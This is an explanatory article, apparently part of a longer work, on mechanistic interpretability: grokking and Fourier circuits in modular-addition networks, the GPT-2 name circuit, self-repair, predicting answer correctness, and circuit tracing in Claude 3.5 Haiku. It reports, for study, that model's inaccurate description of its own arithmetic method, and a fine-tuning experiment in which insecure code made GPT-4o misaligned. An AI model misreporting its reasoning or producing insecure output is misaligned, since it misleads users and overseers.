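Jonas and Kording could not work out a microprocessor's algorithm from a perfect diagram of its transistors, but researchers have done the equivalent for some small neural networks. In the best-studied case, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, 2023) trained a network to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing the total by 113. This is called addition modulo 113. A clock does the same with 12, so three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock. In the network's task, 50 + 80 is 130, so the answer is 17.

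The network is a transformer, the design behind today's language models, but with only one layer. An attention stage combines information from the two inputs, and 512 simple units process the result. The network then gives each of the 113 possible answers a score and converts the scores into probabilities.

### Memorising first, generalising later

There are 12,769 possible pairs of inputs. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of them and tested it on the rest. They used gradient descent with weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step, so only weights that keep reducing the loss stay large. By about 1,400 epochs (passes through the training pairs), the network had memorised the training pairs. Its accuracy on the test pairs stayed low until around epoch 10,000, then rose to nearly 100%.

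Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) measures the delay by dividing the time a network takes to succeed on the test data by the time it takes to fit the training data. Here the ratio is about seven. To succeed on new pairs, the network must have learned a general method, and Nanda and colleagues looked for it in the weights.

### Addition by angles

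They noticed that the network's weights and activity rose and fell in regular waves as the inputs ran from 0 to 112. The network places each number at an angle on a circle, much like an hour hand. The number *a* gets the angle

2πka/113

where *k*, the frequency, sets how many times the numbers wind around the circle. The network uses five such circles at once, with *k* = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. On each circle it combines the angles of the two inputs into the angle for their sum. Going past a full turn leads back to the start, which takes care of the remainder. The combination relies on an identity from school trigonometry,

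cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

and the attention stage and the units carry out the multiplications. Finally, the network scores each candidate answer *c* by how well its angles match those of the sum:

score(c) = Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

The sum runs over the five frequencies, to which the real network gives somewhat different strengths. A cosine is 1 when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns and lower everywhere else, so every term is highest for the correct answer. For 50 + 80, three of the frequencies give these scores:

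| Candidate | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 25 | 0.998 | −0.990 | −0.418 | −0.41 |
| 33 | 0.994 | 0.962 | −0.651 | 1.30 |

With *k* = 14 alone, 25 scores almost as well as the correct answer, 17. The two numbers differ by 8, and 14 × 8 = 112, so the step between them on this circle is only 1/113 of a turn short of a full turn. Adding *k* = 35 lowers the score of 25 to about 0.01, while 17 scores 2. But 33 still scores 1.96 with both frequencies, and a third frequency is needed to bring its score well below that of 17.

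A single frequency would be enough in principle, because 17 scores highest, but its lead over 25 is only about 0.0015. The ratio of two answers' probabilities grows exponentially with the gap between their scores, so to make 17 a hundred times as probable as 25, the network would have to multiply its scores by about 3,000. Weight decay penalises the large weights this would require. Several frequencies that have different near misses give the correct answer a clear lead with much smaller weights.

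### What the algorithm predicts

Anyone with this formula can work out by hand which answer the network will give to any pair of numbers. But the trained network is nearly always right, so someone who knows only that it adds modulo 113 can predict its answers just as well. The formula is more useful for predicting things that do not follow from the task, such as the scores the network gives to wrong answers and the effects of damaging it.

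Nanda and colleagues found that the formula accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's scores across all pairs and candidates. When they replaced the network's scores with the formula's, the loss on the test pairs fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, so the formula performed slightly better than the network at addition.

Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss considerably, while removing all the other frequencies lowered it by 70%. Blocking the ten directions (a sine and a cosine for each frequency) through which the units affect the scores raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 expected from guessing at random among the 113 answers.

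Nanda and colleagues had built this explanation by studying the same network, so they also trained four more networks from different random starting weights. All four used the same method and responded the same way when their main frequencies were removed.

### What the training rule left open

The networks learned different frequencies. One of the four learned 2, 9, 19 and 31, and another learned only 40, 44 and 53. All five networks finished memorising at about the same time, but they generalised at different times. They were all trained with the same rule, gradient descent, so knowing the rule was not enough to predict which frequencies a network would learn or when it would generalise.

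Knowing the learned mechanism did explain the delay in retrospect. Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies from the first network's scores at each stage of training and measured how much worse it did on the training pairs. The damage grew steadily from about 1,400 epochs, which means the network was coming to rely on the circles long before its test accuracy changed. The sudden improvement began at around 9,400 epochs, as weight decay removed the memorised answers that had been interfering. Networks trained without weight decay or something similar never generalised, and networks with enough training data showed no delay.

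Someone tracking the five frequencies during training could have predicted the improvement, but Nanda and colleagues identified those frequencies only after training. They suggest tracking all 56 possible frequencies instead, which avoids this problem but works only for this task. They also say they have no general way to predict when such sudden improvements will happen.

Later theory has made some progress on the timing. *The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) treats the period after memorisation as a slow drift through weight settings that all fit the training data perfectly, towards those with the smallest weights. In a simulation of this drift, the training loss was exactly zero throughout, yet the network began to generalise after about 1,000 steps and formed circles. The equations are approximations and reproduce a delay that researchers already knew about, but they show that a network can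 go on learning a general method after it has stopped making mistakes on the training data.

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) partly answers the question of which frequencies win. It studied a simpler network, without attention, that adds modulo 23. Each of the network's 512 units ended up with a single frequency. The paper proved, for a simplified version, that the frequencies compete within each unit. The winner is the one that starts out strongest and whose waves in the unit's incoming and outgoing weights are closest to the right alignment. A researcher can read the random starting weights, unlike the fact that Scriven's doctor lacked. Nobody has shown that the winning frequencies in Nanda's transformer can be calculated from its starting weights in the same way.

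It is also unclear why training produces waves at all. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that a network's ability to add with waves does not mean that training must produce this method, and that an earlier theoretical analysis had assumed that waves were the right way to describe the weights. It tries instead to derive the waves from statistics of the training data. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) examines the influence of the learning rule by comparing networks trained under different rules to add modulo 31. It ranks each network's frequencies by the size of its first-layer weights, without using any data, and then keeps or removes the highest-ranked ones. Both kinds of network depended on their leading frequencies, but the one trained with a changed rule depended on more of them.

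### Clocks and pizzas

The method can also vary between networks. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks to add modulo 59. They called Nanda's method the Clock and found a second one, which they called the Pizza. Both methods place the numbers on circles. The Clock adds the two numbers' angles, whereas the Pizza uses the midpoint between the two numbers, which lies inside the circle. On an ordinary clock face, the pairs 1 and 3, 12 and 4, and 10 and 6 all add up to 4 modulo 12, and their midpoints all lie on the straight line through 2 and 8. A network can therefore get the answer from the line on which the midpoint falls.

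The Pizza has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, though the first pair adds up to 8 and the second to 10. Modulo 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but the midpoints of nearly opposite ones lie close to the centre, and the scores shrink accordingly:

score(c) = |cos(πk(a − b)/59)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/59)

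With *k* = 1, the first factor is 1 when the inputs are equal and about 0.03 when they differ by 30. The Clock's formula has no such factor.

Both kinds of network gave the right answer to every pair, so nobody could tell them apart by their answers. Zhong and colleagues distinguished them by damaging them. When they cut the Pizza network down to one circle, its overall accuracy fell to 33%, and to zero for inputs certain distances apart, as the formula implies. The Clock network's accuracy did not depend on the distance between the inputs. As in the crab's stomach, different mechanisms produced the same behaviour (degeneracy), but here the researchers could derive each network's pattern of failure from its algorithm.

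The strength of attention, which Zhong and colleagues could vary, largely determined which method a network learned. Networks with strong attention mostly learned the Clock, which needs attention to perform multiplication, and networks with weak attention mostly learned the Pizza. Wider networks needed stronger attention to switch from the Pizza to the Clock. The algorithm can therefore be predicted reasonably well from the architecture, but only for networks that use circular representations. By the paper's strict criterion, 34% of the one-layer networks did, and only 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. Zhong and colleagues left a detailed analysis of the others for later work.

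*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that the Clock and the Pizza are variants of one algorithm. It compares this algorithm to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, a result about identifying a number from its remainders. For example, if a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder narrows the answer to a group of numbers, and only one number below 91 belongs to both groups.

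A frequency narrows the answer in a similar but less exact way. For 50 + 80, frequency 14 gives high scores to 17 and to numbers eight or sixteen places away, such as 25 and 33. Frequency 35 gives high scores to 17, 59 and 88. Of these numbers, only 17 has the top score on both frequencies; 59, for example, scores 0.998 on frequency 35 but only 0.29 on frequency 14.

From this account, McCracken and colleagues derived a prediction of how many frequencies a network needs. Suppose that it picks *m* frequencies at random for addition modulo *n*. The correct answer will lead every rival by more than δm, with a probability of at least ρ, if

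m > 2 ln(n / (2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

For *n* = 113, an even chance (ρ = 0.5) and δ = 0.1, the right-hand side is about 3.9, so four frequencies are enough. Multiplying *n* by ten raises the number needed only to six. Nanda's five networks used between three and five frequencies. McCracken and colleagues trained networks of several designs on a wide range of moduli, and the number of frequencies did grow roughly with the logarithm of *n*.

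The two papers describe the networks at different levels of detail, so they do not really contradict each other. A researcher who knows only the shared algorithm can predict the number of frequencies in networks of either kind, but not that a damaged Pizza network will fail on nearly opposite numbers while a damaged Clock network will not. That prediction requires knowing which variant the network uses.

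Claims about shared algorithms have failed before. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended Nanda's result to other mathematical operations, such as combining two ways of reordering a list. According to McCracken and colleagues, a later team trained networks on reorderings under identical conditions and concluded that the networks used a different method. So even in a tiny network, an account that fits the data can turn out to be wrong, and researchers need to measure how good an account is.

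### From a mechanism to a proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a network's mechanism to prove that its accuracy cannot be below a certain figure. They trained 151 networks to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The networks were right 99.92% of the time on average.

One can establish this figure without knowing the mechanism by running a network on all 64⁴ (about 17 million) sequences, which takes around 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) arithmetic operations. Testing every sequence soon becomes impossible as the sequences get longer or the vocabulary gets larger.

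Knowing the mechanism reduces the computation needed to check the networks' accuracy. The networks give about 3.4 times as much attention to a number as to the next lower one, and they copy whatever they attend to, so the largest number usually wins. The order of the numbers hardly matters. Gross and colleagues proved that if a network is right on certain simpler sequences, each made from at most three different numbers in the full sequence, it must also be right on the full sequence. Checking only the simpler sequences takes about 2²⁵, or 34 million, operations and guarantees an accuracy of 95.3% on average. A shorter proof, which relies on more of the mechanism, takes about 2²¹, or 2 million, operations but guarantees only 70.2%.

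The guarantee weakens because the explanation is incomplete. Wherever the researchers cannot say what a component does, they have to assume in the proof that it does the most harm possible. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes such proofs as a way of judging explanations, since a more accurate explanation requires fewer worst-case assumptions and so supports a tighter guarantee. Gross and colleagues found that, among their own networks, proofs of the same length tended to give tighter bounds for those that fitted the explanation more closely.

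The same worst-case assumptions make the method hard to scale. Suppose a network has 100 unexplained components, and each can raise or lower a score by 0.1. If their effects are unrelated, they mostly cancel out, and the total error is typically about 1. A proof has to allow for all 100 effects having the same sign, which gives an error of 10. In one attempt by Gross and colleagues, small approximations in several parts of a one-layer network combined into an error bound orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee useless. Larger models have many more parts where such approximations can combine. Gross and colleagues suggest that researchers may have to give up proof and argue about what typically happens instead.

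A proof of this kind also needs an exact definition of success. Such a definition exists for finding the largest of four numbers or adding modulo 113, but not for writing a helpful reply to a message.

### Theory that predicts training

Other researchers want to predict how training will go without first analysing the parts of the finished network. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) call this project learning mechanics in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*. They hope it will relate to mechanistic interpretability roughly as physics relates to biology. They think neural networks are hard to understand because they are complex, not because they are opaque, since a researcher can record every weight at every step of training.

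The single-weight network trained earlier illustrates one of their examples. Its loss was (2w − 6)², which is lowest at w = 3. The curvature of this loss, or how quickly its slope changes, is 8. For a loss of this shape, gradient descent converges only if the curvature is below 2 divided by the learning rate η. The earlier learning rate of 0.05 gives a limit of 40, so training works. A learning rate of 0.3 gives a limit of 6.7, which is below the curvature, so a weight that starts at 1 jumps to 5.8, then −0.9, then 8.5, moving further from 3 each time.

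When researchers train a typical real network with plain gradient descent on all the data at once, its sharpness (the curvature in the steepest direction) climbs to about 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and then stays near that value. Someone who knows only the learning rate can therefore predict where the sharpness will settle, even in a network with a very large number of weights. Theorists can explain fairly well why the sharpness stops rising there, but they cannot fully explain why it rises.

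The best-known regularities are scaling laws. Within a family of networks, the loss on new data falls as a power of the network's size, the amount of data or the computation used in training. If the exponent for computation were −0.1, ten times as much computation would lower the loss by about 21%, because 10^(−0.1) is 0.79. Engineers measure the exponent on small networks and extrapolate to large ones. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that no theory can yet reliably derive the exponent in advance from the data and the architecture. The extrapolation is therefore a statistical prediction from past cases, like forecasting a stroke patient's recovery from how earlier patients recovered.

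Some predictions concern changes to the training procedure. Engineers usually train a network on a batch of examples at a time. If they double both the batch size and the learning rate and take half as many steps, training often follows nearly the same course. A mathematical account of the noise in training predicts this. For very simplified networks, theorists can solve the equations of training exactly. The solutions show, for example, that networks without non-linear steps learn the strongest patterns in their data first.

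Simon and colleagues seek averages and totals, and say that tracking the individual weights of a large practical system seems almost hopeless. Their title is a forecast about a young field. They concede that engineers still train networks with methods found largely by trial and error, and that theory plays little part in this work.

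## Circuits inside language models and whether they predict success and failure

The network that adds modulo 113 has one layer and one task. A language model is also a transformer, but it has many layers and uses the same weights for every kind of text, so any part that researchers isolate may have other functions. Most of its output has no single correct answer. Researchers have therefore mostly picked narrow tasks with a single correct answer, worked out how a model performs them, and tested the explanation's predictions.

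### Heads that continue a repeated pattern

A transformer keeps a long list of numbers for each token of the text, and each layer adds its results to these lists, which researchers call the residual stream. The results come from attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and from blocks called MLPs, which process the numbers at each token separately. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) divides a head's work into selecting which earlier token to take information from and determining what to take. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's list into a score for every possible next token.

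In 2021 researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, described a pair of heads that continue a repeated pattern. Suppose a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and the word "Aunt" appears again later. The heads work in three steps.

1. At "Sally", a previous-token head records that the token before it was "Aunt".
2. At the second "Aunt", an induction head searches the earlier tokens for one with a record that matches "Aunt", and finds "Sally".
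3. The induction head copies "Sally" forward, which raises its score as the next token.

This mechanism should work for any two tokens, including pairs that never occur together in ordinary writing. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Interpretability in the Wild* by giving a small model repeated strings of random tokens, which are very unlike most training text. Two suspected induction heads both found the right earlier token and raised its score.

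*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) is the main study of how induction heads contribute to in-context learning, which is a model's ability to make better predictions as it gets further into a text. The paper measures this by subtracting the average loss at the 50th token from the loss at the 500th. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) gives causal evidence from an ablation on artificial token sequences. Without their induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights predicted the next token no better than chance. A model with 3 billion weights got much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of randomly chosen other heads made little difference.

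Induction heads appear abruptly during training, and *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) found that longer contexts delay their appearance. Someone who knows that a model has these heads can predict that it will be able to continue patterns it has never seen, but not which patterns it will meet. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* points out that in-context learning makes it harder to anticipate what a model will do after a long text.

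### How GPT-2 small picks a name

Wang and colleagues wanted to explain, from beginning to end, how a language model handles a piece of ordinary language use. They chose GPT-2 small, a model with 124 million weights and 144 attention heads that OpenAI released in 2019. If a sentence begins "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the natural next word is "Mary". The model scored the right name higher than the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 sentences of this type.

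The researchers traced the answer backwards from the output. They ran the model on a sentence but replaced what one head sent along one route with what it had sent on a version of the sentence with three unrelated names. If the gap between the scores of "Mary" and "John" shrank, that route had carried information the model needed. They started with the heads that affect the output directly, then looked for the heads that affect those, and so on. The main steps, in the order the model runs them, are these.

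1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads detect that the name has occurred before and record where.
2. At the end of the sentence, S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) pick up this record and steer the next group of heads away from "John".
3. Name-mover heads therefore attend mostly to "Mary" and copy that name to the output.

The duplicate-token heads mainly pass on a name's position rather than the name itself. Altering only the recorded position reduced the score gap at least 88% as much as disrupting the S-inhibition heads themselves. Swapping in a different repeated name at the same position reduced it less than 8% as much.

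The circuit also contains induction heads, which surprised the researchers because this task has no pattern to continue. Their output also points to the first "John". Someone who knew these heads only from their original description would not have predicted this use. Jonas and Kording's warning about processors, whose transistors serve many programs, therefore applies to some extent to language models.

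The full circuit has 26 heads in seven groups. When Wang and colleagues replaced the output of all the other heads with averages, the circuit kept 87% of the score gap. To test whether the circuit also predicts how the full model responds to damage, they removed sets of heads from both. The two responded alike when the researchers removed random sets or whole groups. But when they searched for sets that would make the two differ, they found some for which the discrepancy was as large as 87% of the original gap.

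### Compensation for missing heads

Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, and the score gap fell by only 5%, although removing the heads that copy the answer to the output should have ruined the model's performance. Other heads, which do not normally move the name to the output, had started to do so. These backup heads take over within the same run because they receive different input from the damaged layers before them. The weights stay the same, so this involves no learning, unlike the recovery of language after a stroke.

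Wang and colleagues suspected that this compensation came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns to work without them. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) showed that dropout is not necessary, by finding compensation in a model with 7 billion weights that was trained without it. They used 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. When they ablated the attention heads in layer 18, for example, those in layer 20 contributed more to the right answer. Some late MLPs, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, these two effects made up for about 70% of the loss.

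Individual cases can be far from that average. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads in several families of models as they processed ordinary text. If a head adds 0.5 to the score of the right token, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the model has compensated for 0.3. This compensation differed widely from one token to the next, even for the same head. Sometimes the later layers overcompensated and the prediction improved. A researcher who knows how much compensation a head gets on average still cannot predict what removing it will do to a particular answer.

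Part of the compensation is a side effect of arithmetic. Before computing the final scores, the model divides the residual stream by a number that grows with the stream's overall size. Removing a head often makes the stream smaller, and dividing by a smaller number raises everything that is left. Suppose that the right token has a score of 10, that a head contributes 0.5 of it, and that removing the head scales up the remainder by 2%. The new score is

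(10 − 0.5) × 1.02 = 9.69

so the loss is 0.31, although the head contributed 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling may account for about 30% of the compensation they measured.

Newer work suggests that some compensation is part of a model's normal operation rather than a response to damage. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer added, even in an undamaged model. The more the first layer adds, the more the next one reverses. Suppose one layer adds 10 to some quantity and the next subtracts 3. If a researcher removes the first layer's contribution, the second has nothing to reverse, so the total falls by 7 instead of 10. The smaller drop can look like repair, but it results from the way the second layer normally responds to the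 first. This can't explain the backup name movers, however, because GPT-2 is one of the two families in which Patrawala and colleagues did not find the pattern.

Ablations have clearer effects when researchers remove everything that responds to a certain kind of input. In *The LLM Language Network* (2025), Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues adapted the test neuroscientists use to locate the language network in a person's brain. They gave 18 language models sentences and lists of made-up words, and picked out the units that responded much more strongly to the sentences. Switching off these units badly damaged the models' performance on language tasks, while switching off randomly chosen units did not. A researcher can therefore use units' responses to predict what kind of ability a model will lose without them, much as a neurologist can with a brain scan. The selected units matter more for language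 than random ones, but they may also do other things. The same approach found specialised units for reasoning and for social understanding in some models but not in others, so an ablation result from one model may not hold for another.

### Forecasting whether an answer is correct

An ablation tells researchers about a damaged model, but people mostly use intact ones. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested whether a known mechanism helps to predict which of an intact model's answers are correct. They were most interested in prompts that differ from the ones on which researchers had identified the mechanism. The model was Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which has 8 billion weights, and it performed five tasks:

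- finding the name that occurs only once in a short passage, as in the task from Wang and colleagues
- judging whether a price lies between two limits
- naming the country in which a city lies
- answering multiple-choice exam questions
- following an instruction to pretend not to know the Harry Potter books

For each task, the researchers changed the prompts in two ways that should not affect the right answer. For example, they replaced American names with Chinese ones, replaced dollars with another currency, or added typing errors. For one of the changes to the exam questions, they added an option with the claim that the correct answer was A. They chose these changes because they made the model less accurate. With Chinese names, its accuracy on the name task fell from 98% to 83%.

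The researchers' best method, counterfactual simulation, starts from a simple account of how the model gets correct answers. For the name task, the account is that the model first determines whether the answer is the first or the second name, then outputs the name in that position. The position is a causal variable, an intermediate result that the answer depends on. To locate it in the model, the researchers trained a search procedure on 10,000 pairs of prompts that the model had answered correctly. They trained the procedure to find a part of the model's internal activity that can be copied from one run into another to change the answer as the account predicts.

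They then use this part to check the model's answer to a new prompt. Say the new prompt mentions Li and Wei, and Wei decides to give somebody a book. The answer is Li, the first name. The researchers also have an old prompt, which the model has answered correctly, in which Carl and Dora are at work and Carl gives somebody a book. There the answer is Dora, the second name. They copy the stored position from the new run into the old one. If the model had worked out "first" in the usual way, the old run should now end with "Carl". If it still ends with "Dora", the new run probably did not store the position that the account requires. The researchers repeat this with many old prompts and calculate

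score = transplants with the expected result / all transplants

If nine transplants out of ten work, the score is 0.9, and the model's answer to the new prompt is probably right.

Huang and colleagues compared this with two common methods, the model's confidence and a probe. Confidence is the probability the model assigns to the words of its own answer. A probe is a simple classifier trained to distinguish right answers from wrong ones using the model's internal activity. Ordinary probes use activity from a convenient place, such as the last token of the prompt, without any explanation of what that activity does.

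They measured success by AUC-ROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1. Suppose a method gives two correct answers scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and two wrong ones 0.7 and 0.2. The correct answer has the higher score in three of the four possible pairs of a correct and a wrong answer, so the AUC-ROC is 0.75. The table below gives results for seven of the ten changes, with the better-performing versions of the confidence score and of counterfactual simulation.

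| Change to the prompts | Model's accuracy | Confidence | Ordinary probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names: Chinese names | 98% → 83% | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Prices: different currency | 96% → 91% | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Cities: prompt in another language | 90% → 86% | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.939 |
| Cities: unusual examples | 90% → 78% | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| Exams: misleading extra option | 65% → 55% | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
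| Harry Potter: longer passages | 97% → 96% | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.860 |
| Harry Potter: reworded request | 97% → 92% | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation was the best method for eight of the ten changes, and Huang and colleagues report an average improvement of 13.84% over earlier methods. Its advantage was smaller on familiar prompts, where an ordinary probe did better on the price task (0.955 against 0.907) and slightly better on the Harry Potter task. Knowing the mechanism was most useful when conditions changed.

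A further test with cities shows this. Each prompt began with two examples that paired a city with its country, both from the same country. When that country was Vietnam, the model was right 89% of the time, and confidence and counterfactual simulation separated its right answers from its wrong ones equally well (AUC-ROC of about 0.93 for both). When it was Suriname, accuracy fell to 72% and the AUC-ROC of confidence fell to 0.74, while that of counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.93.

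The advantage was smaller on the exam questions, where researchers knew only part of the mechanism. The questions range from abstract algebra to international law, and the known part covers how the model selects one of the listed options but not how it works out which is right. On familiar questions, counterfactual simulation did slightly worse than confidence (0.785 against 0.810). With the misleading extra option, it did better than confidence, but by a much smaller margin than on the name task.

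Activity can also affect the answer without helping to predict whether it will be right. Transplanting some activity in early layers reliably changed the answers, but that activity did not help the researchers distinguish right answers from wrong ones. They think this is because the model computes it easily even when it goes on to make a mistake. To be useful for prediction, a variable has to come from a step that the model sometimes gets wrong.

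These are forecasts in a limited sense. Counterfactual simulation uses the model's own answer and needs several more runs, so it predicts whether the answer is correct after the model has given it but before anyone has checked it. Value probing, which needs less computation, measures how clearly the internal activity matches one of the variable's possible values, and it can work from the prompt alone. It was usually less accurate, with an AUC-ROC of only 0.611 for Chinese names. Huang and colleagues did not try counterfactual simulation on a model with 70 billion weights because the extra runs take too much computation in large models.

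The method's main limitation is that it predicts whether an answer is correct, not what an open-ended reply will say. It needs a task with a known right answer and an account of the steps that lead there. The researchers left out the replies they could not classify as right or wrong, which were less than 10% of the total. The method might suit an AI assistant that copies figures from a patient's record for a doctor, because the correct figure for each place can be specified, but not one that writes letters of condolence, because nobody can specify the variables that determine a good letter.

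### Where the name algorithm fails

Wang and colleagues had already used their circuit to predict that, if GPT-2 small finds the answer by avoiding the repeated name, repeating both names should cause more errors. They tested this by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" after the two people are introduced and before John gives something away. The model then gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% for ordinary sentences. When the added sentence mentioned John instead of Mary, the rate was only 0.4%, so the extra length does not explain the increase. This is a successful statistical prediction from a learned mechanism, although Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have found such simple examples without the circuit.

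Errors did increase, as predicted, but the published algorithm implies that they should have increased much more. The algorithm lists the names, removes any that occur more than once and outputs the one that remains. If both names occur twice, no name remains, and the model should do no better than chance. Yet the model still ranked the right name above the other more than three-quarters of the time.

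Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) investigated this mismatch in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*. In their version of the test, the right name scored on average about 2.1 higher than the wrong one, which makes it about eight times as likely. They also tried passages that mention "Mary" a third time. If the circuit suppresses whichever name occurs most often, the model should now answer "John", but it still gave "Mary" about three times the probability of "John".

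The circuit on its own did even better than the full model, with a score gap of 3.17 compared with 1.23 when Mary was mentioned three times. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the way researchers test a circuit. They replace everything outside it with averages, including most of the routes into the heads that detect repeated names. They leave open only the route for the second "John", because that was the only token that mattered in the original sentences. The circuit therefore always avoids "John", however often "Mary" occurs. In the full model, an important S-inhibition head divides its attention between the repeated mentions of both names. The circuit therefore gets the right answer because of how researchers isolated it, even though the full model solves the task differently.

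When Nainani and colleagues searched for circuits that handle the changed passages, they found all the same heads, with some added connections from the extra mentions of Mary. The new circuits shared 92% of their connections with the original one when the name Mary occurred twice and 85% when it occurred three times. Wang and colleagues had identified the right parts, and most of these parts kept their functions. Their three-step summary failed because it left out connections that had no effect in the sentences they had studied. Someone relying on that summary would have expected the model to guess in one case and choose the wrong name in the other.

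This result also suggests that counterfactual simulation could reject correct answers. Huang and colleagues assume that a model is probably wrong when it has stopped using the known mechanism, but GPT-2 succeeded with two repeated names, where the known account of its method no longer applies. This problem did not seriously harm their results on the name task, but every version of the task they used repeated only one name.

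### Tracing circuits in a larger model

Finding the name circuit took a separate investigation of a task chosen in advance. In March 2025 Anthropic published a method for tracing the computation behind a model's response to almost any short prompt. Jack Lindsey and colleagues applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from late 2024, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Single units in such a model usually respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. The researchers therefore trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the output of the model's MLPs using a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at any time. People can label many of these features, for instance as "sport". For a given prompt, the researchers draw a graph of how the active features strengthen or weaken one another and the model's output.

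In one case the model had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended with "grab it", and it wrote a second line ending with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were already active at the end of the first line. When the researchers suppressed them, the model wrote a different line that ended with "habit". When they inserted a feature for "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green" and no longer rhymed. The researchers had expected to show that the model does not plan ahead, but they found that it does. Knowing the mechanism let them predict how an intervention would change the last word, but not the words leading up to it.

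Another case was the sum 36 + 59. One group of features estimated the total, while another computed that its last digit must be 5, because 6 + 9 ends in 5. Together they gave 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the method taught in schools, adding the digits and carrying the 1, so a model's own account is not a reliable guide to the method it uses.

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even then, the graphs captured only part of the computation, and interpreting one for a prompt of a few dozen words took hours. Each graph also describes a single prompt that the model has already processed. To predict behaviour on other prompts, researchers have to propose a general mechanism and test it on those prompts, as Nainani and colleagues did with the name circuit.

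A feature's label can easily suggest the wrong mechanism. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) found that GPT-2 small failed the name task on 75% to 93% of the prompts in which the object was "the keys". One feature, labelled "cryptographic keys", was about 56 times as active on failures as on successes. Removing it did not improve accuracy on these prompts, which went from 6.7% to 4.4%. This is evidence against the explanation that the model failed because it confused door keys with encryption keys. When the researchers repeated the analysis with other random sets of prompts, different features ranked highest.

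They also counted any first word other than the right name as a failure, whereas Wang and colleagues only compared the scores of the two names. A sentence such as "John gave the keys to" can naturally continue with "the", which would count as a mistake. This way of counting may explain much of the effect. The name circuit explains why the model scores "Mary" above "John", but not whether it will write a name at all. A probe on the model's raw activity did predict these failures well, with an AUC-ROC of 0.93, though mostly by detecting the word "keys".

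Patrawala and colleagues' finding that layers partly reverse one another also matters for methods based on features. One layer may add a feature that the next removes, so a researcher who examines only the first layer can mistake it for something the model goes on to use. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that this favours transcoders that span several layers, like Anthropic's. They also think it helps explain why researchers often have to amplify a feature to extreme levels before the model's behaviour changes. Experiments at such levels can show what a feature can do, but they are weaker evidence of what it does when the model runs normally.

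## Predicting how further training changes a model's conduct

Developers often fine-tune a finished language model, which means training it further on a much smaller set of examples to suit it to a particular job. Fine-tuning uses the same gradient descent as the original training. Developers can read the training rule, every example and often every weight. Even so, the results of a 2025 fine-tuning experiment surprised both the researchers who ran it and the experts they had surveyed about what to expect.

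### Insecure code and harmful advice

Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) describes how Jan Betley and colleagues at the non-profit Truthful AI came across the result. They fine-tuned several models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, on 6,000 coding requests paired with answers that contained security flaws. Nothing in the data labelled the code as insecure. The team was interested in how well models can describe themselves, so they asked the fine-tuned GPT-4o to rate the security of its own code, and it gave 15 out of 100. It then rated its alignment, meaning how well its conduct fits human values and goals, at 40.

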